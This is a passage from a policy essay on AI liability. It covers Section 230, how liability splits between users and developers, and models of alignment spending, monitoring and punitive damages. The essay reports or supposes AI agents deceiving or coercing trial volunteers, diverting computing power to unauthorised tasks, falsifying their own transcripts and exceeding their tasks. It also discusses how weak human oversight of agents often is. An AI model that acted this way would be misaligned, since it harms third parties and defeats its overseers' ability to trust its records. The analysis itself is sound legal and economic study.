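A user who spreads a libel can still be liable even if the developer is held responsible for composing it. In *Whodunit?*, Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who uses AI, perhaps without realising it, to gather stories for a few dozen readers. The AI invents a scandal, the blogger posts it, and it goes viral. Under ordinary US libel law, a private person named in the post could sue the blogger for carelessly repeating the lie.

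Pearson would give users a "negligence shield". A victim could hold the user liable for an AI's wrong only by proving that the user was reckless, meaning that the user thought of the risk and ignored it. The shield would cover other torts and crimes as well as libel. Users would lose it if they had technical expertise in AI, if the same model had already done something similar under their supervision, or if they deliberately chose a model obviously designed to be dangerous.

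The model's developer would be liable instead of the user, or the company that marketed the model would be, if that was a different company. Pearson argues that these companies know which prompts tend to go wrong and can block just those, while a user worried about liability would have to avoid AI for many harmless tasks. The companies wouldn't be liable for malicious or reckless use.

This is a sensible division for the blogger, who gained little and couldn't have predicted the error. But two features of the proposal could undermine it. Pearson would let a company defeat the shield by requiring new users to take a tutorial on the model's dangers, reasoning that they would then have the necessary knowledge. A developer could make everyone click through five minutes of slides and shift most of the liability back to them. The definition of recklessness also favours people who never think about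 the risk over those who consider it and carry on.

Section 230 might protect some users in the blogger's position, since it covers a "user" of an online service as well as a provider. In 2006 California's Supreme Court held that a woman who reposted someone else's article online was immune. If the AI company counts as the creator of the scandalous text, a blogger who only pasted it could make the same argument. The company and the blogger would then each want the other to be treated as the creator. A blogger who had asked for something scandalous, or rewritten the result, would have a weaker claim to immunity.

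### Purchases and cancellations

Section 230 is a poor fit for most of what agents do. If an agent cancels a stranger's trade fair, the stranger's complaint is about the cancellation, not about a false statement someone read. The stranger would lose just as much if the agent had written nothing for a human to read.

Section 230 applies only if the claim treats the developer as a publisher or speaker. It isn't enough for the developer to show that the agent cancelled the booking by sending a message to another computer, and that a message is information. The Ninth Circuit has enforced this limit in cases about conduct. In 2019 it let Santa Monica stop rental websites from processing bookings for unregistered homes, because the rule concerned the transactions and didn't require the sites to monitor or remove listings. In 2021 it let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's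 speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at more than 100 miles an hour, because the claim was about a dangerous design and didn't depend on the sons' messages.

The message that cancels the stranger's booking may also fail the requirement that someone other than the platform created it. If the user asked only to cancel her own reservation, the model produced the command that cancelled the stranger's. That command is more like the invented line in the builder's review than the corrected spelling.

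Under other laws, liability depends on who acted, which is still unsettled for AI agents. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that under the federal hacking statute, a person rather than an AI agent does the "accessing", Techdirt reported. Techdirt noted that it is hard to work out which person. A user who set the task and a developer whose model chose the method could each argue that the other did the accessing.

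Some of an agent's actions consist of publishing. Suppose a landlord dictates to an agent a false complaint about a tenant, intended for his lawyer, and the agent emails it to everyone in the building. The landlord wrote every word, so the developer has a plausible section 230 defence if the tenant sues for libel. The tenant could reply that the agent alone chose the recipients, and that this choice caused the harm. The developer would answer that deciding who receives a message is what a publisher does, and *Suddeth* gives that argument some support.

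## How the split of liability affects spending on alignment

If section 230 protected developers when agents cause harm, users would often be the only people to sue. Whether that would make agents more dangerous depends largely on how it would affect spending on alignment, the work of getting a model to do what people intend without harming anyone. Economists find that for ordinary products, in the simplest case, it doesn't matter whether the buyer or the seller is liable, because the price adjusts. That result depends on conditions that AI agents often don't meet.

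### The care model

Let x be the amount a developer spends on making an agent safe, and y the amount users spend on checking its work. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either of them spends more, and each accident causes harm h. The best outcome for society is the one with the lowest total of

x + y + p(x, y)h.

Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) uses this formula for an injurer and a victim, such as a driver and a pedestrian, but it works equally well for two parties who can each prevent harm to a stranger. A precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than the harm it prevents, so the aim isn't to prevent every accident.

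Here is an example with invented numbers. Users give an agent a million tasks a year, and each task has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a stranger $50,000 of harm. The expected result is 100 accidents and $5 million of harm a year. The developer could spend $2 million on alignment, which would cut the harm by 60%. Users could spend $1 million between them on checking, which would cut whatever harm remained by 25%.

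| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $5m | $5m |
| Checking only | $1m | $3.75m | $4.75m |
| Alignment only | $2m | $2m | $4m |
| Both | $3m | $1.5m | $4.5m |

Alignment alone is best. Once the agent is aligned, checking still costs $1 million but prevents only $500,000 of harm.

A developer that was strictly liable for all the harm would pay for alignment, because its total cost would be $4 million with alignment ($2 million for the alignment and $2 million for the remaining harm) and $5 million without it. Under negligence, it would also pay for alignment if courts treated alignment as reasonable care, because spending $2 million would spare it $5 million in damages. The strangers would then bear the remaining $2 million of harm.

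### How prices can pass the incentive to the developer

Suppose instead that users are strictly liable, can pay damages, and know how safe each agent is. They would check an unaligned agent's work and expect to spend $4.75 million on checking and damages, whereas they would skip checking an aligned agent's work and expect to pay $2 million in damages. They would therefore pay up to $2.75 million more for the aligned agent. Since alignment costs the developer only $2 million, the developer would build the aligned agent.

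The agent causes the same 40 accidents whoever is liable. Only the price differs, because a liable developer would add $2 to the price of each task to cover the damages it expects to pay. None of these figures depends on who owns the output. The price increase somewhat supports the idea that a party who bears liability should share in the value, but the developer gets its share through the price and needs no rights in the output.

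Shavell finds a stronger result for products that injure their own buyers. If buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, firms take the right amount of care even when nobody can sue them, because buyers pay less for dangerous products. This doesn't hold for harm to strangers, because a user who isn't liable to the people her agent harms has no financial reason to pay for their safety. The law therefore has to make someone liable to them.

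*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar result for a developer that sells model access to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. In one version, the developer and each business negotiate both the access fee and the business's own safety spending. If a regulator moves some of the businesses' existing liability to the developer, the fee rises, but safety spending and profits stay the same.

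In Tsoy's model, adding new liability can raise or lower spending on alignment. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety work. But if safety work can't reduce much of the new cost, profits fall and companies invest less. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

Tsoy also finds that the developer may spend too little on safety regardless of who is liable, because it invests before it negotiates its fees and then captures only part of the value. Suppose the developer in the invented example could get only half of the $2.75 million that alignment is worth to users. It would receive $1.375 million for work that cost $2 million, so it wouldn't do it. This problem is more likely with large business customers than with consumers, who don't negotiate the subscription price.

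### When users can't judge an agent's safety

Someone who gives an agent 500 tasks a year would wait, on average, 20 years for an accident with the unaligned agent and 50 years with the aligned one, so she can learn almost nothing from her own experience about which is safer. She has to rely on advertising, reviews and whatever test results the developer publishes.

If users can't tell the two agents apart, they won't pay extra for the aligned one, and the developer can't recover its $2 million. Users who are liable will then check the unaligned agent's work, for a total cost of $4.75 million. Making the developer liable reduces the total to $4 million, because alignment then saves the developer money even if no customer notices it. Shavell likewise finds that firms without liability take no care when buyers know only the average risk across the market.

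Underestimating the risk can be just as damaging. If users can identify the aligned agent but think accidents are a quarter as common as they really are, they will pay only $750,000 more for it. The price argument works better for a bank, which can run its own tests before buying an agent, than for a florist.

The argument is also weaker if users are liable only for negligence, which Shavell describes as the dominant rule in practice. A user who takes reasonable care then owes nothing, whichever agent she has. An aligned agent would save users the $1 million cost of checking, but alignment costs twice that. Users would pay more than $1 million for it only if courts treated choosing an unsafe agent as negligent in itself.

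### When users can't pay

Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment like one for $30,000, since that is all they can lose. If their assets are low enough, they take no care.

Suppose each user in the invented example can pay only $10,000 per accident. Together they expect to pay $1 million with the unaligned agent and $400,000 with the aligned one. Even if they know exactly how safe each agent is, alignment is worth only $600,000 to them, so the developer doesn't build the aligned agent. Checking would cost them $1 million and save them $250,000, so they don't check either. All 100 accidents happen, and the strangers bear $4 million of the $5 million loss.

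Users will also give the agent too many tasks, since each one causes $5 of expected harm but they expect to pay only $1 in damages. Shavell's example is a power company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence. Suppose checking cost users only $400,000. Under strict liability, they still wouldn't check, because it would save them just $250,000. Under negligence, they would check, because it would free them from the whole $1 million bill. But that wouldn't help alignment, since users who had checked would owe nothing with either agent.

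One remedy Shavell suggests is to extend liability to someone who has assets and can control the injurer. A large AI developer fits that description quite well, because it has far more money than most users and can retrain the model. Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets or insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep people with little money out of worthwhile activities.

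An indemnity can undo some of the benefit of making the developer liable. Suppose strangers can collect their full losses from the developer, which then recovers what it can from users who can't judge safety. If each user can pay $10,000, the developer bears $40,000 per accident. Alignment then saves it $2.4 million, so it still spends the $2 million that alignment costs. If each user can pay $20,000, alignment saves the developer only $1.8 million, so it no longer spends the money. Indemnities like the one Anthropic requires from US consumers therefore reduce spending on alignment most when users have money but can't tell which agent is safer.

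Developers can be judgment-proof too, as the bankruptcy of Character Technologies suggests. A start-up with $2 million would lose everything whether strangers won $2 million or $5 million from it, so alignment that reduced the damages from $5 million to $2 million wouldn't save it anything.

### When both sides should take care

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 book on the costs of accidents helped establish the idea of the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. People arguing about AI liability often try to identify that party. Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

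Shavell notes that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, in which case only the party that can do so more cheaply should act. But alignment and checking each prevent only some of an agent's accidents, so sometimes both are worth paying for.

Suppose again that checking costs $400,000. The total cost is now $4.15 million with checking alone, $4 million with alignment alone, and $3.9 million with both. Users can prevent an accident for less than the developer can, since checking an unaligned agent costs $16,000 per accident prevented and alignment costs about $33,000. But leaving safety entirely to users would mean 75 accidents a year, compared with 30 if the developer also aligned the agent.

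Users who were liable, solvent and well informed would pay for an aligned agent and also check it themselves. If they were solely liable but couldn't judge safety, they would still check the agent, but the developer wouldn't align it. If the developer were solely liable instead, it would align the agent, but users with nothing at stake wouldn't check it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party without exposure to it will invest too little.

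Splitting every loss in fixed percentages between the developer and users doesn't solve this. If the developer always paid half, alignment would save it $1.125 million once users were checking, less than the $2 million alignment costs. To make both precautions worthwhile, the developer would have to bear at least 89% of each loss and the users at least 80%, which adds up to more than 100%.

Comparative fault can lead both sides to take care where fixed shares fail to, because each side's share depends on what it did. Suppose courts treat both alignment and checking as reasonable care. If users check but the developer doesn't align, the developer is the only careless party and owes $3.75 million, so it would rather spend $2 million on alignment. If the developer aligns but users don't check, the users owe $2 million, so they would rather spend $400,000 on checking. How a court would have divided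 the damages if both had been careless makes little difference, as Shavell observes about injurers and victims.

That still leaves strangers with $1.5 million of harm that no one's carelessness caused. The law could make the developer strictly liable for it and hold users liable only when they fail to check. The developer and users would both still take care, and the strangers would be compensated.

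Courts would need to know which precautions are worth their cost. In the original example, checking an aligned agent costs $1 million and prevents $500,000 of harm. If courts blamed users for skipping the check, users would start checking and the total cost would rise from $4 million to $4.5 million.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could be careless even if its competitors were no better. But this reasoning is harder to apply to alignment work than to a radio, whose price and function were easy to check. Outsiders can't easily find out how many accidents another $2 million of alignment work would prevent,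 and the developer may not know either.

### Harms too large for anyone to pay

An AI disaster could cost more than any company owns, and after the worst disasters there might be no courts left to award damages. Liability for ordinary accidents therefore gives developers too little reason to prevent catastrophes. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to make developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

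Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. When these patients sue, they would receive compensation for their injuries plus a share of the expected cost of the catastrophe that the same misalignment could have caused. Weil calculates a plaintiff's share as

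S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that courts could never make the company pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is all the harm from the system that courts can compensate. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if halving the injuries would halve that risk, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

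Suppose the agent in the invented example also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so N is $100 million. A stranger who loses $50,000 has suffered 1% of the $5 million in ordinary harm. If her injury is typical, she receives 1% of N, or $1 million, in punitive damages. If preventing injuries like hers would reduce the risk of disaster only half as much as average, she receives $500,000.

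These punitive damages would reward alignment more precisely than ordinary damages do. A filter that stopped half the everyday accidents but left the risk of disaster unchanged would halve the compensation the developer paid. The developer would still owe the full $100 million in punitive damages, split among half as many people. Research that halved the risk of disaster would save the developer $50 million even if the everyday accidents continued.

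The hardest part is estimating N. Weil suggests testing whether a model could follow each path to disaster, and then how likely it would be to do so. Jurors would use only what a reasonable person could have known when the company trained or released the model. But if experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, N could range from $1 billion to $1 million. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge", but replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. That is true, but a jury has to name a sum, while a regulator deciding which tests to require can work with a rough range.

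US law would also have to change. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that didn't happen, according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The Supreme Court has said they should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation, and $1 million in punitive damages would be 20 times $50,000 in compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow punitive damages for harm that didn't happen.

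In replies to readers, Weil accepts that the scheme would work poorly if disasters came without smaller accidents first, and that companies might remove these warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. If the developer in the example could prevent all 100 everyday accidents, nobody could sue, and it would pay none of the $100 million. Weil would give heavy weight to the link between each injury and the catastrophic risk, but this can't help when there are no injuries to sue over.

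In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against three scholars who see liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. He bases his case on the idea that liability can make companies pay for the harm they cause others. For catastrophes, this depends on reforms that US law has not yet adopted.

Companies that could pay for a shared disaster might still do too little to prevent it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert computing power from their owners' work to unauthorised tasks. Diverting more power raises the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Investors take that chance into account when deciding how much AI capacity to buy, but each ignores how much their own purchase adds to it.

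### The cost of too much caution

Making the developer strictly liable adds $4 to the cost of each task in the invented example, $2 for alignment and $2 for the remaining harm. Suppose a user's agent could find a security flaw in software that many people use. The task is worth $3 to her and $5 to everyone else, so it is worth doing, but she won't pay $4 for it. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for the remaining harm once it had aligned the agent, so it would charge only $2 extra and she would go ahead.

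The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for foundation models (large general-purpose models), partly because it takes more account of benefits that go to outsiders. But negligence also encourages tasks that aren't worth their risks. A task worth $3 to the user and nothing to anyone else would go ahead under negligence, although it costs society $4. The case for negligence is therefore stronger for medical research than for gym bookings, where almost all the benefit goes to the user.

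A theoretical example from Pinter gives another reason to expect mixed results. In it, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it falls on one industry and worse off if it falls on another, because prices and investment shift between the two. This suggests that a uniform increase in developers' costs could help in some industries and do harm in others.

Fear of mistakes by courts can also make companies too cautious. Shavell shows that people may take more care than is worthwhile if a court might underestimate how careful they were. For an AI developer, the easiest extra precaution is often to switch a feature off. A developer would block all cancellations if doing so saved it $1 million in damages and lost it $300,000 in subscriptions, even if users lost $3 million worth of convenience. xAI's threat to suspend features in Minnesota over possible fines suggests that companies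 consider this kind of precaution.

Developers of open models have fewer ways to respond when damages go up. A developer that gives away its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has no price to raise and can't update or recall copies that other people have downloaded. Strict liability might therefore end some free releases whose benefits outweigh their harm.

Exempting open models is also risky, because some businesses would switch to them if liability made commercial agents more expensive. In Tsoy's model, a business that relies on an open model generally has less safety investment behind its product, because it no longer benefits from the work a commercial developer does for all its customers.

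Mukherjee and Chang offer a possible middle course. If a user deliberately gets around robust safeguards, a court could treat this as an unforeseeable act for which the developer isn't liable. This defence, which they don't regard as absolute, would protect an open developer that took safety seriously. But if anyone with modest skills can strip out the safeguards, a court may doubt that they were robust.

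Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has broader doubts about using lawsuits to govern AI. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he argues that software drove American growth partly because software companies were so hard to sue, and that lawsuits could stop this growth. He complains of "casino dynamics", in which a few lucky people win large sums. He also thinks liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. Still, he isn't sure that AI companies should keep the protection software companies have had.

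Ball's most original proposal is to have AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use of an agent. A florist might get generous protection from the developer and a hospital much less. In return for taking part, developers would be shielded from tort claims. This could make the price argument work, because a florist's AI negotiator might have far better information about accident rates than the florist does, and could negotiate a lower price for a riskier agent.

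One of Ball's readers objected that the harder question is what happens to injured strangers who have no contract with anyone. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for them. But if the shield protects the developer from strangers' claims, neither the developer nor the florist has much reason to pay for it. Legislators would have to require it, and Ball allows for minimum standards.

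Ball's point about managers is a serious objection to relying on damages after a catastrophe. It is less persuasive against Weil's proposal, which would make a company pay large sums after small accidents, while it is still in business.

### Alignment, refusals or disclaimers?

A developer that is liable for harm benefits from fewer successful claims against it. It could reduce them by spending on alignment, but it could also write a disclaimer, make the agent refuse more tasks, or produce paperwork that looks good in court.

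Developers can easily add disclaimers to their contracts, but a disclaimer can protect them only from claims by users who agreed to it. Liability to third parties therefore gives developers more reason to change the agent itself. When a contract can remove the liability, developers may just add a disclaimer instead.

A chatbot that avoids a few sensitive topics is still useful for most things, so its developer is tempted to rely on refusals. Refusals reduce an agent's usefulness more, because people pay for agents to act. A developer whose agent refused every booking would soon lose customers, so the developer has to find ways for the agent to book things without harming anyone.

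Developers can sometimes prevent harm without alignment work. A confirmation step in OpenClaw could have prevented the removal at the Melbourne gym, even though Claude would have been just as inclined to test the flaw. For everyday harms, if a confirmation step costing $200,000 prevented the same 60 accidents as $2 million of alignment work, the developer should choose the step. But the step works only for actions that someone thought to make subject to it. An agent that avoids harming strangers in general would also be safer in situations nobody anticipated, and ordinary damages reward the developer for that added safety only when such situations lead to lawsuits.

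Many harms never lead to a successful lawsuit. The stranger at the gym, for example, is unlikely ever to sue. If only one victim in four sued successfully, alignment would save a liable developer $750,000 instead of $3 million, so the developer wouldn't spend $2 million on it. Courts could make up for this by awarding four times the loss to those who do sue successfully. Weil notes that punitive damages typically serve this purpose when a defendant has harmed many people and few of them are likely to win.

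The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects what kind of safety work developers do. Kierans and colleagues warn against following set safety procedures without engaging with the risks. A negligence rule could encourage this if courts accepted a completed checklist as reasonable care. One compromise Ball considers, a safe harbour protecting companies that follow approved practices, could have the same effect.

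Shavell illustrates the problem with an example from driving. A court can find out how fast a driver was going, but not how often she usually looks in her mirror, so negligence gives her a reason to slow down but little reason to use the mirror. Strict liability encourages both, because she pays for the accident whatever caused it. Much alignment work is also hard for a court to check. It can see whether a developer ran a standard safety test, but it will struggle to judge how hard the researchers tried to understand a strange result.

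## How the split of liability affects monitoring

Some failures never appear in a developer's tests, so somebody has to notice them once people are using the agent. The user and the developer see different parts of what an agent does, and liability rules can encourage or discourage monitoring by either of them.

### What the user and the developer can each see

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. A user who gives it 100 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of seeing that mistake in a year. A developer serving a million tasks can expect about 100 such mistakes. If they share a cause, the developer can look for it and change the model for everyone. A user who sees one mistake can't tell whether it is rare or common, and couldn't retrain the model anyway.

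Developers can also learn things about how people supervise their agents that no single customer could find out. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Experienced users more often let the agent act without asking first, but they also interrupted it more often.

The user knows things the developer doesn't, such as what the task is for. If an agent deletes 4,000 files, the log could look the same whether it did what she asked or destroyed her company's archive. Likewise, cancelling a stranger's trade fair looks like any other successful cancellation to someone who doesn't know which event was the user's. The developer may therefore recognise few of its 100 mistakes until somebody complains, and a stranger may not know whom to complain to.

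### When knowledge creates liability

Some rules make a company liable only if it knew about a problem and failed to act. Under such a rule, a company can protect itself by not looking for problems, much as online services could before Section 230.

Lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 show how monitoring can produce evidence against the company that does it, though they concern conversations with ChatGPT rather than an agent's actions. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations in June 2025 but didn't alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Survivors allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The plaintiffs also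 allege that OpenAI overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

If OpenAI had never screened conversations, the plaintiffs would have had no flag to cite, though they could have argued that not screening was careless. British Columbia's own suit accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A design claim depends less on what the company knew about one account.

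The invented agent from the alignment example shows how much the liability rule matters. It causes 100 accidents a year, each costing a stranger $50,000. Suppose one flaw causes them all, and the developer could find and fix it after 20 accidents by monitoring the agent, at $1 million a year.

| When the developer is liable | Its cost without monitoring | Its cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Only for harm from flaws it knew about | $0 | $1m |
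| For all harm (strict liability) | $5m | $2m |
| For harm that reasonable monitoring would have prevented (negligence) | $4m | $1m |

Monitoring saves society $3 million, but under the first rule the developer is better off not monitoring. Strict liability removes the advantage of not monitoring, because the developer pays whether or not it knew. Negligence also removes it if courts treat the failure to monitor as a fault.

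Strict liability gives developers a weaker reason to keep records than to find flaws. An injured third party must still prove that the agent caused the loss, which may be impossible without logs. Records showing that the developer knew of the danger could also support punitive damages. A developer might therefore monitor the agent closely but delete the logs soon afterwards, unless courts held missing records against it.

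Logs can also be wrong. During the Hugging Face intrusion, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts, according to the Institute for Law & AI's article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

### Duties after release

US product liability law can require a seller to warn people about a danger it discovers, or should have discovered, after the sale. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the risk must be substantial enough to justify the burden of warning them, and the seller must be able to identify and reach the people who need the warning. Courts have traditionally also required makers of prescription drugs to keep testing and monitoring their products.

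A developer that hosts its model has a weak excuse for monitoring it less closely than a drug company monitors its drugs. The developer has its customers' contact details and can see the agent at work, whereas a drug company has to rely on reports from doctors and patients. But a drug company owes this duty to people its product may injure, and it is uncertain how far courts would extend the duty to harms such as a lost booking.

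The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to track, document and report serious incidents. LawAI points out that the Act defines these incidents by harms such as death or serious damage to property, which may exclude a cyberattack that damages nothing physical. The European Commission interprets the duty as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, but its interpretation isn't binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the Commission's AI Office but didn't report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

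California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The developer chooses which assessments to do, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing less. To keep developers from benefiting from wilful blindness, LawAI recommends requiring them to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also recommends requiring them to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

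### Privacy and models the developer can't see

Monitoring means looking at what customers are doing. Suppose a developer's software catches 90% of serious mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks. If 100 of a million tasks involved serious mistakes, the software would flag 90 of those and about 10,000 harmless tasks. Employees who reviewed every flag would read customers' work on more than 100 harmless tasks for each mistake they found.

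Much of that work is confidential. About half of the 203 programmers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed worked on projects involving proprietary code, and about half on projects involving sensitive data. A developer with unlimited liability might keep all records for years, which adds the risk that someone steals them. Automatic screening and short retention periods would reduce these risks, but short retention leaves victims with less evidence.

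When a model runs on the user's own machine, the developer doesn't see its tasks or mistakes. Riedl and Desai note in *AI Agents and the Law* that models without safety training often have to run this way, which takes suitable hardware and technical skill. Making the developer liable might change how it trains such a model or whether it releases it, but it can't lead the developer to monitor the agent, because only the user has the log. In other cases, a developer may see part of what the agent does. Andrew's agent in Melbourne combined OpenClaw with Claude, so Anthropic may have been able to see the commands Claude produced, while OpenClaw's programmers, whose software carried them out, may have seen nothing.

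### Can users supervise an agent?

Users are the obvious people to supervise an agent when the developer can't, and they are already supposed to under the standard terms. But they may not be able to do it well.

The safety driver in Uber's fatal Arizona crash was a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

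One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the reading the operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

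A user can be in a similar position. If a company designs an approval screen that shows "cancel booking 4471" but not whose booking it is, her click will look careless afterwards, even though the company left out the fact she needed.

Recent experiments suggest that people miss many errors even when they have the information needed to catch them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew Python complete short tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 79% of the cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

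People who often delegated work to agents did no better than others, though skilled programmers did. Seeing an obvious failure may have helped briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks were much shorter than most real projects. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% in the second round, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out, but ordinary users rarely get such prompt feedback.

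Actions may get less scrutiny than outputs. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of programmers said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a risky command or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions. This is a problem for contracts like Anthropic's, which make users responsible for every action, because even people who check outputs carefully may be approving actions by habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this habit "approval fatigue".

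The survey relied on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on how people supervise AI in real workplaces is only beginning.

Liability might make users more careful, but neither study tested that, and the survey gives some reason to doubt it. Among programmers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. A gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

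An agent's developer partly determines how well users can supervise it. Programmers who inspected a list of the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several dangerous types of action. If an agent showed users a similar list before changing their bookings or files, more users might notice a mistake. Making users solely liable would give the developer little reason to build such a feature unless customers would pay for it.

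### The Barcelona model

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, examines who should be liable when checking an AI's output is costly and imperfect. In its model, a decision-maker such as an architect chooses between a safe design and a risky one. The risky design earns him more but may harm others by more than he gains.

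An AI system advises its user. With probability p its information is sound and its advice correct. Otherwise the advice is no better than a coin toss. The user can pay to check the information, and a check exposes unsound information with probability m. If the design causes harm, his reputation suffers even when someone else pays the damages. The developer can invest in raising p above a baseline that everyone knows, but the user can't see whether it has.

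If the decision-maker is liable, he checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because the decision-maker won't pay more for an improvement he can't see. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but the decision-maker may check too little and take too many risks. If he fears for his reputation, he may instead check too much or avoid risks worth taking.

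Making the decision-maker liable can therefore be better only if it leads him to check. In an example from De Chiara and colleagues, a risky activity is worth 4 to him. Before he gets any advice, it has a 30% chance of doing 20 in harm to others and 4 to his reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of unsound information. User liability is then better when the baseline p is between 14% and about 65%. Above that, developer liability is better, even though a liable user would keep checking until p reached 89%. The case for making developers liable gets stronger as AI becomes more reliable.

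Better checking can also make the AI less accurate. If users catch 80% of the unsound advice, a liable developer pays only for the other 20%, so it gains only a fifth as much from each improvement in accuracy.

As in the alignment example, dividing each loss in fixed shares doesn't remove the trade-off. The law could instead make the developer liable only if the user checked. But users might then check just to shift liability to the developer, and a court would need proof that they had checked. A record of someone clicking "approve" would be poor proof, because programmers often approve actions without looking closely.

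The model assumes that both sides can pay, that no contract moves the loss back to the user, and that only one developer is involved. Its decision-maker knows how good his checks are, unlike the confident participants who missed hidden errors. He also checks advice before anyone acts on it, whereas an agent may have cancelled the booking before anyone checks. The developer in the model does no monitoring after release, so the model can't show what would be lost if liability discouraged that monitoring.

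As in the alignment example, making users liable works well in the model if they can see how accurate the AI is. Reliable public test results would therefore strengthen the case for user liability, at least for users who can pay.

### Do records protect a careful developer?

Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. A company accused of negligence can use it to show what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead. They cite research on nuclear operators, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good risk-management records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. Records could also help courts work out who made a mistake, which is already difficult when a doctor relies on an AI tool.

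A developer has to decide whether to keep records before it knows what they will contain. Suppose an engineer writes a memo in March listing 12 wrongful cancellations by the agent. If the developer adds a confirmation step in April, the memo helps it defend a claim over an accident in May. If it does nothing, the memo may be the victim's best evidence.

Documenting problems is therefore safest for a developer that can fix them, which may be hard at present. LawAI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by leading models. A company with a backlog that large has reason to worry about what its own files will show in court, and its employees may learn not to write problems down. Kierans and colleagues describe how "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let safety problems persist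 in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even as companies followed formal procedures.

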